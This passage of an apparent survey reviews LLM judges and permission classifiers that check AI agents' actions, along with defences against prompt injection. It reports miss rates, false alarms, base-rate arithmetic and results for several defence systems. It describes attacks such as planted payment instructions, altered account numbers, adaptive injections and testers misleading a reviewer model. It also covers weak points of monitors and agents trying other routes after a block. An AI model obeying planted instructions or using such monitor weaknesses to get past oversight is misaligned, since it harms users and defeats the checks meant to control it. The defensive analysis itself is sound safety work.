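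The 268 misses had more varied causes. StepGuard failed to recognise a malicious purpose in 19.8% of them. Three other causes accounted for 17.5% each: misunderstanding what a tool does or overlooking its malicious use, missing a breach of authorisation or privacy, and missing a risk that built up over several steps. Another 16.4% involved planted instructions that could be recognised only from context. In one miss, an agent submitted work under another person's name. StepGuard found no injection, data leak or damage to a system and passed the run.

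The judges' accuracy depends partly on their training data. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful intent raised accuracy on TS-Bench-Harm by 8.3 points. Extra examples may help less with detecting breaches of authorisation, because what counts as a breach depends on the request.

### Long runs and the search for the faulty step

Finding the step where a run went wrong is harder than telling whether it went wrong. Random guessing is right half the time on the yes-or-no question, but 2% of the time when picking one step from a run of 50.

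Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, built a system that first maps which steps used the results of which earlier ones. It then traces how suspicious steps affected the outcome and picks the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. On Who&When, a set of 184 human-annotated failed runs, it picked the exact step in 52.7% of cases with its best model. Its accuracy was 45.8% on runs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps. The seven other methods did worse at every length.

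The system came within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of all runs. A model that read the whole record at once did so in 68.5%, but it picked the exact step only 17.9% of the time, so the mapping mostly helps to choose between neighbouring steps. A near miss may be good enough for a person who will read that part of the record anyway, but software that has to undo the faulty action needs the exact step.

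These figures are of little use for estimating false alarms, because every run in the collection had failed and the system had that information. Most of the faults were failures of competence. In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. The retrieved table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but an agent left it out, and the final answer was five instead of six. The agent was pursuing the user's goal but made a mistake. A standing order the user didn't request might be easier to locate, because the action itself departs from the request, but Deng and colleagues didn't test such cases.

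This kind of failure is also hard to notice. Zhao and colleagues tested how well methods could pick out failed runs without being told the outcome. They measured the chance that a method ranks a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method reached 0.850 on programming tasks but only 0.665 on simulated customer service.

### Judging from a shortened record

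A long run may not fit into what a judge can read, and a system may hide parts of it for other reasons. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested what this does to verdicts. They took runs from four benchmarks and showed each to the same judge in full and in shortened form. The run and the right answer stayed the same. Across seven models and four ways of instructing them, the share of correct verdicts lost was:

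- 31.0% when a single high-level action replaced several small operations and their results;
- 30.9% when part of the work happened inside a subagent and the judge saw only the order and the result;
- 20.3% when a marker replaced an earlier part of the history.

A written summary would have preserved more than the marker did, so the last figure doesn't show how much summaries lose.

When small operations were missing from the record, models that gave only a verdict lost 16.4% of their correct answers, nearly all by switching to a wrong answer. Models that first had to list their evidence lost 34.5%, but about two-thirds of those losses were refusals to decide. A refusal is often better than a wrong answer, since the system can then fetch the missing part of the record.

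When the judges were given the full record again, they corrected 85.5% of the verdicts that shortening had made wrong, and got wrong 5.2% of those that had stayed correct. In a smaller test with two models, restoring only the names of the actions, without their arguments or results, corrected between a third and a bit over half of the lost verdicts. Asking again with the same shortened record corrected 23% to 33%, so part of the loss comes from the judges' inconsistency. The study also looked only at verdicts that were correct before shortening, so it couldn't count wrong ones that shortening corrected. The net fall in accuracy is therefore smaller than 31%.

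Auto mode's classifier, by contrast, did better when Anthropic removed tool results and the agent's messages. The findings are compatible because that classifier still receives every command with its full arguments. A system can leave out a lot of commentary, but it should keep the exact actions and make the rest available to the judge on request.

### One product, several miss rates

Miss rates depend on the test, as auto mode's results show. Anthropic's own figure from March was 17%, while Apollo Research measured 12% on synthetic attacks before the classifier was improved and 7% afterwards. Apollo inserted these attacks into real coding sessions during a two-week pilot, in three sets covering broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats.

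Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a rate for real traffic. The attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted, which could make them easier to recognise than an honest overreach. But Apollo designed them to find the classifier's weak points, which makes them harder to recognise, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. The 7% also includes the attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic before the improvements, and no matching false-positive rate is given.

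Other tests produced far worse results. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three products on tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, and on AgentDojo's attacks. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 unacceptable actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 acceptable ones (37%). With only 24 cases, its true miss rate could easily be 35% or 72%. The checker in OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84 unacceptable actions, and the one in Qwen Code missed 28 of 35. The results can't be used to rank the products because each one judged its own agent's actions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites another external test of Claude Code's auto mode, which found a miss rate of up to 81%. In that test, 36.8% of the actions were outside the classifier's scope, which may partly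 explain the result.

These tests concentrate on tasks where the permitted targets are easy to get wrong. An agent that mostly runs a project's test suite will rarely encounter such a case, so the low and high rates can both be correct for the actions they cover.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a judge has the error rates Anthropic measured in March, a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. An agent on a long job takes 500 acceptable actions that the judge checks. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is

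1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

The judge wrongly blocks an average of two actions per job. Real errors probably cluster, because a judge that wrongly blocks a command will block it every time. Some jobs would then have many wrong blocks and more would have none, but the average would still be two.

Now suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. This rate is an assumption, since none of these tests measures it. Out of a million actions, 100 are dangerous and the judge catches 83. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 999,900, which is about 4,000. The share of alarms that are real is

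83 ÷ (83 + 4,000) ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

The result depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are:

| Dangerous actions | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

This is why a score from a balanced test is a poor guide to daily use. StepGuard raised 56 alarms on the 100 runs that people had labelled, half of which were unsafe, and 44 of those alarms were real. If only 1 run in 100 were unsafe, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real at the same error rates. Overall accuracy is even less informative. Qwen3-Guard, a filter for harmful text, was 71.1% accurate on TS-Bench-Dojo but caught no unsafe actions. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, a judge that approved everything would be 99.99% accurate.

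The number of blocks doesn't show that a judge is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions each would include a block even if no agent tried anything dangerous.

The agent therefore has to be able to recover easily from a wrong block. Auto mode returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way, so two wrong blocks in 500 actions cause two retries. If every block ended the job, wrong blocks would end 87% of these jobs. Sending every alarm to a person would also work badly, because 49 out of 50 would be false and the reviewer would soon stop reading them closely.

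Letting obviously harmless actions skip the judge saves time and computing costs, but it may not reduce false alarms much. If the judge would never have flagged those actions, all 4,000 false alarms remain. Removing them requires giving the judge better information about the actions it does flag, such as whether a repository is public or which job belongs to the user. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, roughly a fiftieth of the measured rate, for half of the alarms to be real.

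Even that wouldn't help with the 17 dangerous actions in a million that the judge lets through. If one such action could do irreparable damage, the agent shouldn't be allowed to take it on the judge's approval alone.

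## What the judgement adds to defences against prompt injection

A judge that misses some dangerous actions can still be useful if other defences catch them. Developers have many other defences against prompt injection, which differ in what they check:

- Input filters check whether incoming text looks like an attack.
- Source and provenance tracking checks who gave an order and where each value came from.
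- CaMeL and IPIGuard keep outside text from changing the agent's plan.
- MELON checks whether the agent would take the same action without the user's request.
- AlignmentCheck, Task Shield and Chrome's User Alignment Critic check whether the action serves the user's goal.

Most of these defences can stop an agent from forwarding the user's mailbox, and they do it without interpreting what the user wants. A judge that checks actions against the user's goal therefore has to add something else. In the studies that come closest to isolating its effect, the judge mostly makes the agent more useful, because strict defences block a lot of legitimate work and the judge allows some of it.

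### Filters

An input filter reads what a tool returns before the agent does. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, tested two filters on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. One, a small classifier, flagged 62% of the harmless tasks. The other, which used GPT-4o, flagged none and cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 1.3%. But it ended the run whenever it found an injection, so under attack the agent finished only 21% of the users' tasks, compared with 69% without a defence. In most of the runs the filter stopped, the agent would have ignored the planted instruction anyway.

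A filter can't reliably tell in which runs the agent will obey an injection. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replayed an agent's run up to the moment it read an injection, then let it continue several times. When the agent, Qwen3-8B, acted without reasoning first, the situation at that moment accounted for 91% of the variation in whether it obeyed. With reasoning on, this fell to 62%, so more of the decision came after the point where a filter works. A check on the proposed action runs after the agent has decided, so it doesn't have to predict whether the agent will obey.

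Giving a filter the user's task can make it less crude. In Wang, Zou and colleagues' *AgentWatcher* (2026), a program first estimates which passages in the agent's context led to its latest action. A monitor model then reads only those passages, along with the user's task, the action and a list of rules. One rule exempts instructions that the task needs. In one example, the user wants an electricity bill paid, and a passage contains an instruction to send money to someone else. The monitor reports the injection even though the agent has only looked up a date.

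On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less. When there was no attack, the agent's task completion rate fell only from 73% to 71%. PromptGuard, which examines only the text, cut that completion rate to 40% and still let 13% of attacks succeed. Using information about the task probably explains some of AgentWatcher's advantage, but so may training its monitor on 20,000 examples.

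### Plans that outside text can't change

CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, and Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, both describe it and test it against their own defences. For the electricity bill, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes out the steps, including which result each step needs: search the mail, open the bill, take the amount and account number from it, pay, report.
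2. A second, quarantined model handles the contents of the emails. It can pick out the account number, but nothing it reads can add a step to the plan.
3. An interpreter carries out the plan and checks each tool call against policies that people wrote beforehand.

According to Wang and colleagues, CaMeL's policy for sending email requires that the recipients come from the user and that every recipient be allowed to read the contents. Forwarding the inbox to the stranger would fail both because forwarding isn't in the plan and because the stranger's address didn't come from the user. The policy doesn't restrict what an email to a permitted recipient contains, so an attacker could still insert an advertisement for a scam.

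In Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, whereas 30.7% succeeded without a defence. But under attack, the agent completed only 35.4% of users' tasks with CaMeL, compared with 48.3% without it, and used about seven times as many tokens. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent completed none with CaMeL. Sequeira and Iqbal got a similar result on tasks from both benchmarks, where CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but let through only 31.0% of legitimate runs. Both groups had a reason to show CaMeL's weaknesses, but a fixed plan has an obvious problem with tasks in which the agent must see one result before choosing the next step.

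An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IPIGuard*, loosen the plan in a few places:

1. A model draws up a graph of tool calls from the user's request, the tools' documentation and trusted background information. The graph shows which calls need the results of which others. Where the model can't know a value yet, such as the account number, it leaves a marker.
2. The agent works through the graph in order and fills in the missing values from earlier results.
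3. If the agent needs more information, it may add calls that only read data. It may not add calls that change anything.
4. If the agent finds an instruction in a result, it writes a separate tool call for it. The system doesn't carry out this call, but returns a fake confirmation.

The fake confirmation deals with attacks that need no new tool. Suppose the user wants a bill paid and a planted email demands a payment to someone else. The payment tool is already in the plan, so the attacker only has to change the account number. The model can instead put the attacker's demand in a separate call, and the fake confirmation makes it look as if that demand has been met. The model can then fill in the real payment from the bill.

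With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, IPIGuard reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 13.16% to 0.69%. When not under attack, the agent completed 67.0% of tasks, compared with 68.0% without the defence. The plan provided most of the security. Against the strongest attack, which succeeded 27.2% of the time on an undefended agent, the plan alone cut the rate to 3.2%. Allowing extra read-only calls made the agent much more useful but raised the rate to 4.8%, and adding the fake confirmations then lowered it to 0.6%.

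An and colleagues attribute the rise to harmless acts, such as visiting a website the attacker named. But such a visit can do harm, because the web address can carry private data to the site.

Their design also doesn't support requests such as "read my to-do list and pay the bills on it". The planner can't know in advance which actions the list will call for, and the agent isn't allowed to add them later. They argue that users should avoid such requests, because a planted instruction would look like part of what the user asked for. The warning is fair, but following it would rule out much of the work people want agents to do.

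### Running the agent without the request

MELON does without a plan. It rests on the observation that a hijacked agent acts on the planted text and would do so whatever the user had asked for. Zhu and colleagues test for this each time the agent proposes a tool call:

1. Before the call takes effect, MELON runs the same model a second time with everything the tools have returned so far. In place of the user's request, the model gets a neutral task, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it.
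2. MELON stores whatever tool calls this second run makes.
3. It compares the agent's proposed call, c, with every stored call, h. If sim(c, h) > 0.8 for any of them, it stops the agent.

If the agent also tries to forward the mailbox in the second run, where the user's request is hidden, that request can't have been the reason. MELON stores the second run's tool calls until the task ends, which helps it detect hijacks that take effect later.

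With GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 16.1% to 0.24%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks, down from 80.4%. MELON raised nine false alarms on 97 harmless tasks, and in all nine the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues count these as real security risks rather than errors. The risk is real, but stopping every such task prevents the agent from doing what the user asked.

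These cases show how MELON's test differs from a judgement about the goal. An action can come straight from outside text and still be what the user wanted. It can also result from the user's request without being wanted, as when an agent pays the bill and then sets up a standing order. A second run without that request would probably not set one up, so MELON would let the standing order through.

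It also checks only tool calls. Of 66 attacks that got past it with three different models, 73% succeeded through the agent's reply, for example by getting the agent to recommend an expensive purchase to the user.

The paper's title calls the defence provable. The proof concerns a version that uses n different neutral tasks and averages the similarity scores. If harmless actions have an expected score μ below the threshold θ, then

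P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²),

and a matching formula covers missed attacks. With n = 100, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, the bound is about 0.03%. But the bound requires independent scores, and a hundred runs of the same model on the same emails are unlikely to be independent. The formula for missed attacks also assumes that attacks score above the threshold on average. A bill with an altered account number contains no instruction that would make the second run behave like the first, so more neutral tasks wouldn't help.

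### Judging departures from the plan

DRIFT keeps a plan but uses a model to decide when the agent may leave it:

1. A planner reads only the user's request. It writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should do the job, with a checklist of the values each call needs and where they should come from.
2. Each time the agent proposes a call, a validator compares it with the plan and the checklist. A call that matches goes ahead.
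3. If the call departs from the plan, the validator looks at what kind of tool it uses. Calls that only read data go ahead.
4. If the call would change data or affect a third party, a model judges whether it still fits what the user asked for. If it does, the system adds the call to the plan. Otherwise, the agent has to ask the user.
5. After each call, another component, the isolator, removes any instructions in the result that conflict with the user's request.

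Suppose the bank requires the electricity supplier to be registered as a payee before it accepts a payment. A fixed plan fails if it doesn't include this step. DRIFT's validator can approve the registration, because the bill can't be paid without it. If a hijacked agent proposes to forward the mailbox, the same comparison with the user's goal should lead the validator to refuse.

Li and colleagues added the components one at a time with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo:

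| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator alone | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

The strict plan stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered the task completion rate by 20 percentage points. The validator recovered about three quarters of that loss, but the attack success rate more than doubled. Judging departures from the plan here made the agent more useful and somewhat less secure. The isolator made up for the lost security. It also checks against the user's request, but it checks the instructions in tool results rather than departures from the plan.

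It is unclear how much of the recovered work depended on the model's judgement, because the validator approves read-only calls automatically and Li and colleagues didn't test that rule separately. IPIGuard's results suggest that the rule matters a lot, since allowing extra read-only calls there raised the share of tasks completed from 52.6% to 65.0% without a judgement about the goal.

Flexibility matters more as tasks get longer. A fixed plan did about as well as DRIFT's adjustable one on tasks of one or two tool calls, but its success rate dropped sharply on tasks of three or more. All the defences did badly on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, including DRIFT, although it balanced security and task completion best.

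DRIFT also judges whether an action fits the user's intent, which is a looser test than whether the user authorised it. Its model might approve the standing order as a sensible way to deal with an electricity supplier. The supplier comparison would be allowed without being judged, because every step is read-only.

### Two definitions of indirect injection

Whether the altered account number counts as prompt injection at all depends on the definition. Siu and colleagues gave one in March 2026 that requires two failures at once:

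injection ⇔ (a source behind the action lacks authority) ∧ (H_a = 0)

The July paper drops the second condition. Under its definition, an indirect injection occurs whenever an agent acts on a command from a source without the authority to give it. The paper compares this to the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a program uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority.

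Under the July definition, the planted payment card is an injection. The instruction "bake at 350°F" is also an injection, unless the user's request authorizes the agent to take oven settings from the recipe.

The attacker's change to the account number in the bill is not an injection under the March definition, because H_a returns 1 on the evidence the agent has. If the judge had the supplier's real account number, H_a would return 0 and the change would count as an injection.

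The July definition classifies paying the genuine bill and paying the altered bill the same way. If an account number counts as a command, both payments are injections, and otherwise neither is. Holding that the user gave the bill authority to supply the number doesn't separate the two cases, because that authority covers whatever number the bill contains.

The agent can't use either definition to tell the two bills apart with the evidence it has, because they differ only in who wrote the digits. Even an old bill with a different number wouldn't prove fraud. The July paper's list of legitimate reasons for suspicious-looking actions includes updating a utility payment "after a billing change". Benchmark designers should still include the altered bill, even though it isn't an injection, because otherwise a defence can get a perfect score while letting the agent send the user's money to a thief.

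### Acting on what a file says

Sequeira and Iqbal deal directly with requests that leave the details to a document. Their example is "pay the bill from bills.txt". The account number comes from an untrusted file, as it would in an attack, and yet the user asked for this. Agent-Sentry, which they released in March 2026, records where each value in a tool call came from and uses up to three layers to decide:

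1. A classifier compares the pattern of tool calls and sources with patterns from earlier runs. It doesn't interpret the text. It can allow the call, block it or leave it open.
2. If the call is still open, a program looks up recipients, account numbers and similar values in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call if the values are familiar and come from trusted sources.
3. A model judges what remains. It reads the user's request, the proposed call, the recorded sources, a few earlier calls and a short excerpt of the untrusted text.

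A payment to a new account number in bills.txt reaches the judge because the number isn't on the list and the classifier can't distinguish an honest payment from a hijacked one with the same pattern. The judge can allow the payment because the user asked for it. If an attacker has added "use this account instead" at the end of the file, the judge should block the payment, because the number comes from an instruction where only data is expected. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that a fake invoice that looks real could get through.

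A list of approved values can't replace this last step. In some tasks in one test environment, the user wants to email a colleague named Lily. In another, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but planted text contains an instruction to email the same address. Approving Lily's address would allow the planted email, and leaving it off the list would block the emails the user wants. The judge can check each email against the user's request, which in the calendar task doesn't include sending one.

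On 5,380 runs that the researchers generated, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks. The judge decided only 3.1% of the actions. In a version with hand-written rules instead of the trained classifier, the judge decided 31.0%.

The judge did almost as well alone when given instructions that the researchers had tuned, allowing 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. With untuned instructions, the same model allowed only 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked only 75.5% of attacks. The other layers therefore seem to add little to a well-instructed judge on this data, and their main value is that few decisions depend on the judge's instructions. They also make the system faster, since each call to the judge takes 1.2 seconds.

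The paper's headline figures for the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks are 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked. These come from the version with hand-written rules, which the researchers fitted and tested on the same runs. On runs it hadn't seen, that version allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks, while the version with the trained classifier allowed only 69.1% of legitimate runs. Sequeira and Iqbal attribute much of this drop to the small number of legitimate runs, 126. They also found legitimate requests harder to judge when the user left every important detail to a file. "Pay the electricity bill in my inbox" is such a request, so the lower figures are a better guide to how well the method would handle it.

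The recorded sources are another weak point, because the agent itself reports where it got each value. Agent-Sentry checks some of these reports against the text of earlier results but can't confirm them all.

### A test of two products

Commercial agents combine several of these checks, so a test of the whole product doesn't show what the judge contributes. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run such a test on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex current in mid-July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 injection scenarios ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

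| | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 (auto mode) | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex's Auto-review) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode's classifier works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% covers 720 attempts against each of the three models, it amounts to about two successful attacks. The classifier may not have stopped even those two, since auto mode also scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. A reviewer matters more when the agent is easier to hijack. Many more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without auto-review, which stopped about two thirds of them.

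The comparison between the companies has other limits. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which may have made them more or less effective against other Claude models than against OpenAI's. Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect both products to a browser, so the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions were not tested. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

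Repeating each scenario was a good decision. Jia and colleagues found that, when an agent reasons before it acts, a second run of the same attack can have a different outcome up to 35% of the time. But ten runs of one scenario still test only one attack. If each scenario counts as one test, zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of about 4%.

### Training the agent to make the check

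Attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat checks that look strong on fixed tests. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, propose a defence in reply, RETA, in which the agent judges its own actions. After each tool result, and before its next action, it has to write down:

1. anything in the result that tries to redirect it from the user's task;
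2. why the tool calls it plans follow from the user's request alone, and not from instructions in the results.

The reasoning behind this is that an attacker can reword planted text endlessly but can't change what the user asked for.

The researchers train the agent in two stages. First, an attacker model writes injections. It earns a reward when one works and a further reward for trying new approaches, because otherwise it would keep repeating whatever worked first. The agent then practises on the successful injections. It earns rewards for completing the user's task, for not completing the attacker's, and, with less weight, for the quality of its written check, which another model scores.

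On AgentDojo, with Qwen3-4B as the agent, the results were:

| | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | User's task completed under adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| PIGuard, an input filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
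| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

The four defences perform almost equally against fixed attacks but very differently against adaptive ones. RETA is the most secure, but it completed fewer of the users' tasks under adaptive attack than any other entry in the table. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases for each of six attacks, so RETA's 2.9% represents 7 successful attacks in 240 attempts. On Llama-3.1-8B, only 3 fewer attacks succeeded against RETA than against Meta-SecAlign (9 compared with 12). Both models are also very small by current standards.

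A separate experiment suggests that the written check provides some of the protection. Adding it to a simpler form of training cut attack success rates from 19.6% to 4.2% for fixed attacks and from 40.0% to 27.5% for one adaptive attack. With the full method, the same adaptive attack succeeded 7.5% of the time.

RETA still fails in two ways. Sometimes the agent correctly identifies an instruction as untrusted but carries it out anyway. A separate judge could catch this, since it doesn't act on the instruction itself. In other cases, the agent refuses to use information the task requires, because it came from an untrusted source. The second part of the written check may encourage this. If the agent takes it literally, no payment to the electricity supplier follows from the user's request alone, because the request doesn't contain the account number.

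He et al. didn't compare RETA with CaMeL or IPIGuard. They argue that a fair comparison needs tasks in which both security and success depend on untrusted information, and that current benchmarks lack such tasks.

### The defences and the electricity bill

Paying a bill from an inbox is a task of this kind. Nobody has run all these defences on it, so the verdicts below are inferences from how each defence works. The table leaves out the false report because none of these defences compares the agent's final message with the bank's records.

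| Defence | Forwarded inbox | Note in the bill: "use this account instead" | Altered account number | Standing order | Supplier comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Caught if the text looks like an attack | Caught if the text looks like an attack | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| CaMeL | Caught | Caught only by a policy that would block honest bills too | Caught only by a policy that would block honest bills too | Caught, unless the planner included it | Caught, unless the planner included it |
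| IPIGuard | Caught | Usually caught, through the fake confirmation | Missed | Caught, unless the planner included it | Missed, it only reads |
| MELON | Usually caught | Probably caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| DRIFT | Usually caught | Probably caught, if the isolator removes the note | Missed | Depends on the model's judgement | Missed, it only reads |
| Agent-Sentry | Usually caught | Probably caught by the judge | Missed | Depends on the classifier and the judge | Missed, it only reads |
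| RETA | Usually caught | Probably caught | Missed | Uncertain, its training covers only injections | Uncertain, its training covers only injections |
| Judge that reads only the request and the tool calls | Usually caught | Probably missed, it can't see where the number came from | Missed | Caught if it asks what the user authorised | Probably missed until late in the run |

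## What should follow a verdict, and when to ask the user

What should follow a negative verdict depends partly on whether the agent can finish the task without the blocked action. Suppose an agent is paying an electricity bill. If the judge objects to a standing order that nobody asked for, the agent can drop it and still pay the bill. If the judge objects to the account number, the agent has no other way to pay, and the most useful response is to ask the user, who can ring the supplier. The right response also depends on how much harm it does when the judge is wrong, which will be true of nearly all negative verdicts if dangerous actions are rare.

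### The cost of a wrong objection

The mildest response is a warning. Auto mode adds one when a tool result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A warning does almost no harm if it is mistaken, but it helps only if the agent heeds it. The system can instead block the action and explain why, so that the agent can replan. It can also ask the user or stop the job.

A simple calculation shows how these costs affect the judge. Let p be the chance that an action is unacceptable, H the damage it would do, c the cost of intervening when the action was fine, and r the share of unacceptable actions that the intervention prevents. Intervening is worthwhile if

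r × p × H > (1 − p) × c.

Suppose the damage would take 1,000 minutes to repair. The costs below are invented, but their order is realistic:

| Response | Cost if the action was fine | Share of bad actions prevented | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, and the agent tries another way | Half a minute | All | 0.05% |
| Ask a user who always answers correctly | 5 minutes, mostly waiting | All | 0.5% |
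| Ask a user who catches one bad action in seven | 5 minutes, mostly waiting | One in seven | 3.4% |
| Stop the job | 100 minutes | All | 9.1% |

If an objection only makes the agent retry, the judge can object on slight suspicion. It will have a high false-positive rate and a low miss rate, and the user will hardly notice the false alarms. If every objection ends the job, the judge needs much stronger grounds to object and will let more bad actions through. This is optimistic about retries, though, because a blocked agent may find another route to the same harm.

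Making the response to a flagged action less disruptive does not reduce the harm from missed misalignment, because a miss triggers no response. The tolerable miss rate depends on how much damage a miss could cause, so a rate that is fine for scratch files may be far too high for payments.

### What deployed agents do after a block

After a veto in Chrome, the planner tries again using the critic's feedback. It can return control to the user after repeated failures, though Parker doesn't specify how many failures that takes.

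Chrome also asks the user to confirm some actions, whatever the critic's verdict. It asks before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. These actions are hard to undo, and a mistake that the critic missed would do serious harm. A user paying the electricity bill could notice the altered account number if the confirmation shows it and the user has another number to compare it with.

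Auto mode follows a more detailed sequence:

1. The agent receives a denial with a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block.
2. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action for another attempt.
3. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the program asks the user for approval again.
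4. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

At auto mode's measured false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 acceptable actions would produce 20 wrong blocks. At the 8.5% rate of the first stage alone, about 235 would. Three wrong blocks in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent, so a run of three probably has a common cause. Anthropic originally described the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. Its current documentation attributes repeated blocks mostly to a classifier that lacks information about the user's systems. The user can often tell which explanation is right, so this is a good time to ask.

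The limit matters because each new attempt gives a bad action another chance to get through. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each of three differently worded attempts, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Auto mode originally ended the run at the limit when nobody was available to answer a prompt. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This prevents wrong blocks from ending long unattended jobs, but it also removes the limit on attempts in unattended runs.

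OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer for actions that would leave its sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally works. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex aborts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of one exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents rarely had to ask the user when a reviewer checked their actions. Of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have required 720 prompts.

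### The case for keeping people involved

Wang and colleagues argue that agent security requires human participation because requests are too imprecise to judge every action against, and some of the missing information exists only in the user's head. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate a model judge in the same way.

The argument about missing information is convincing, but it supports asking the user for that information rather than asking them to approve commands. Saying once that "old branches" means local branches untouched for a year communicates the user's preference much more clearly than approving 40 deletion commands one by one.

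The argument about attacks is stronger against some designs than others. Chrome keeps most outside text away from its critic, and auto mode does the same for its classifier. Codex's reviewer reads tool outputs, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. People can also be misled, so the fact that model judges can be doesn't by itself show that a person would do better.

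Wang and colleagues criticize approval prompts because a request such as "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of them, and users respond by clicking "always allow", which permanently widens what the agent may do. They want people to remain the final authority on intent while models reduce the number of decisions people face.

Their last argument is that the industry has already chosen human control. Of the 21 products they examined as of April 2026, 16 let people set boundaries, 15 asked for approval during a run, and 14 supported written policies. By their count, none used "intent anchoring", in which the system checks the agent's actions against the user's ordinary request without requiring the user to make any security decisions. They treat this as a natural experiment in which independent companies all found human participation more reliable.

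The survey's count of zero out of 21 products seems too low. The sample included Claude Code, and Anthropic had launched its auto mode, whose classifier fits the definition, in March 2026. The count should therefore have been at least one, unless the survey excluded research previews, a restriction it doesn't state. Codex was also in the sample, but OpenAI released its reviewer only in late April, perhaps after the survey had closed. Chrome wasn't in the sample, but Google had announced a critic for it that makes this kind of check in December 2025, which shows that a major company had already adopted the idea.

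All three companies kept a way to refer decisions to the user, so Wang and colleagues' claim that products still involve people holds. But their stronger claim, that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe, does not fit auto mode. When auto mode's classifier approves a command, the command runs without needing anyone else's review.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

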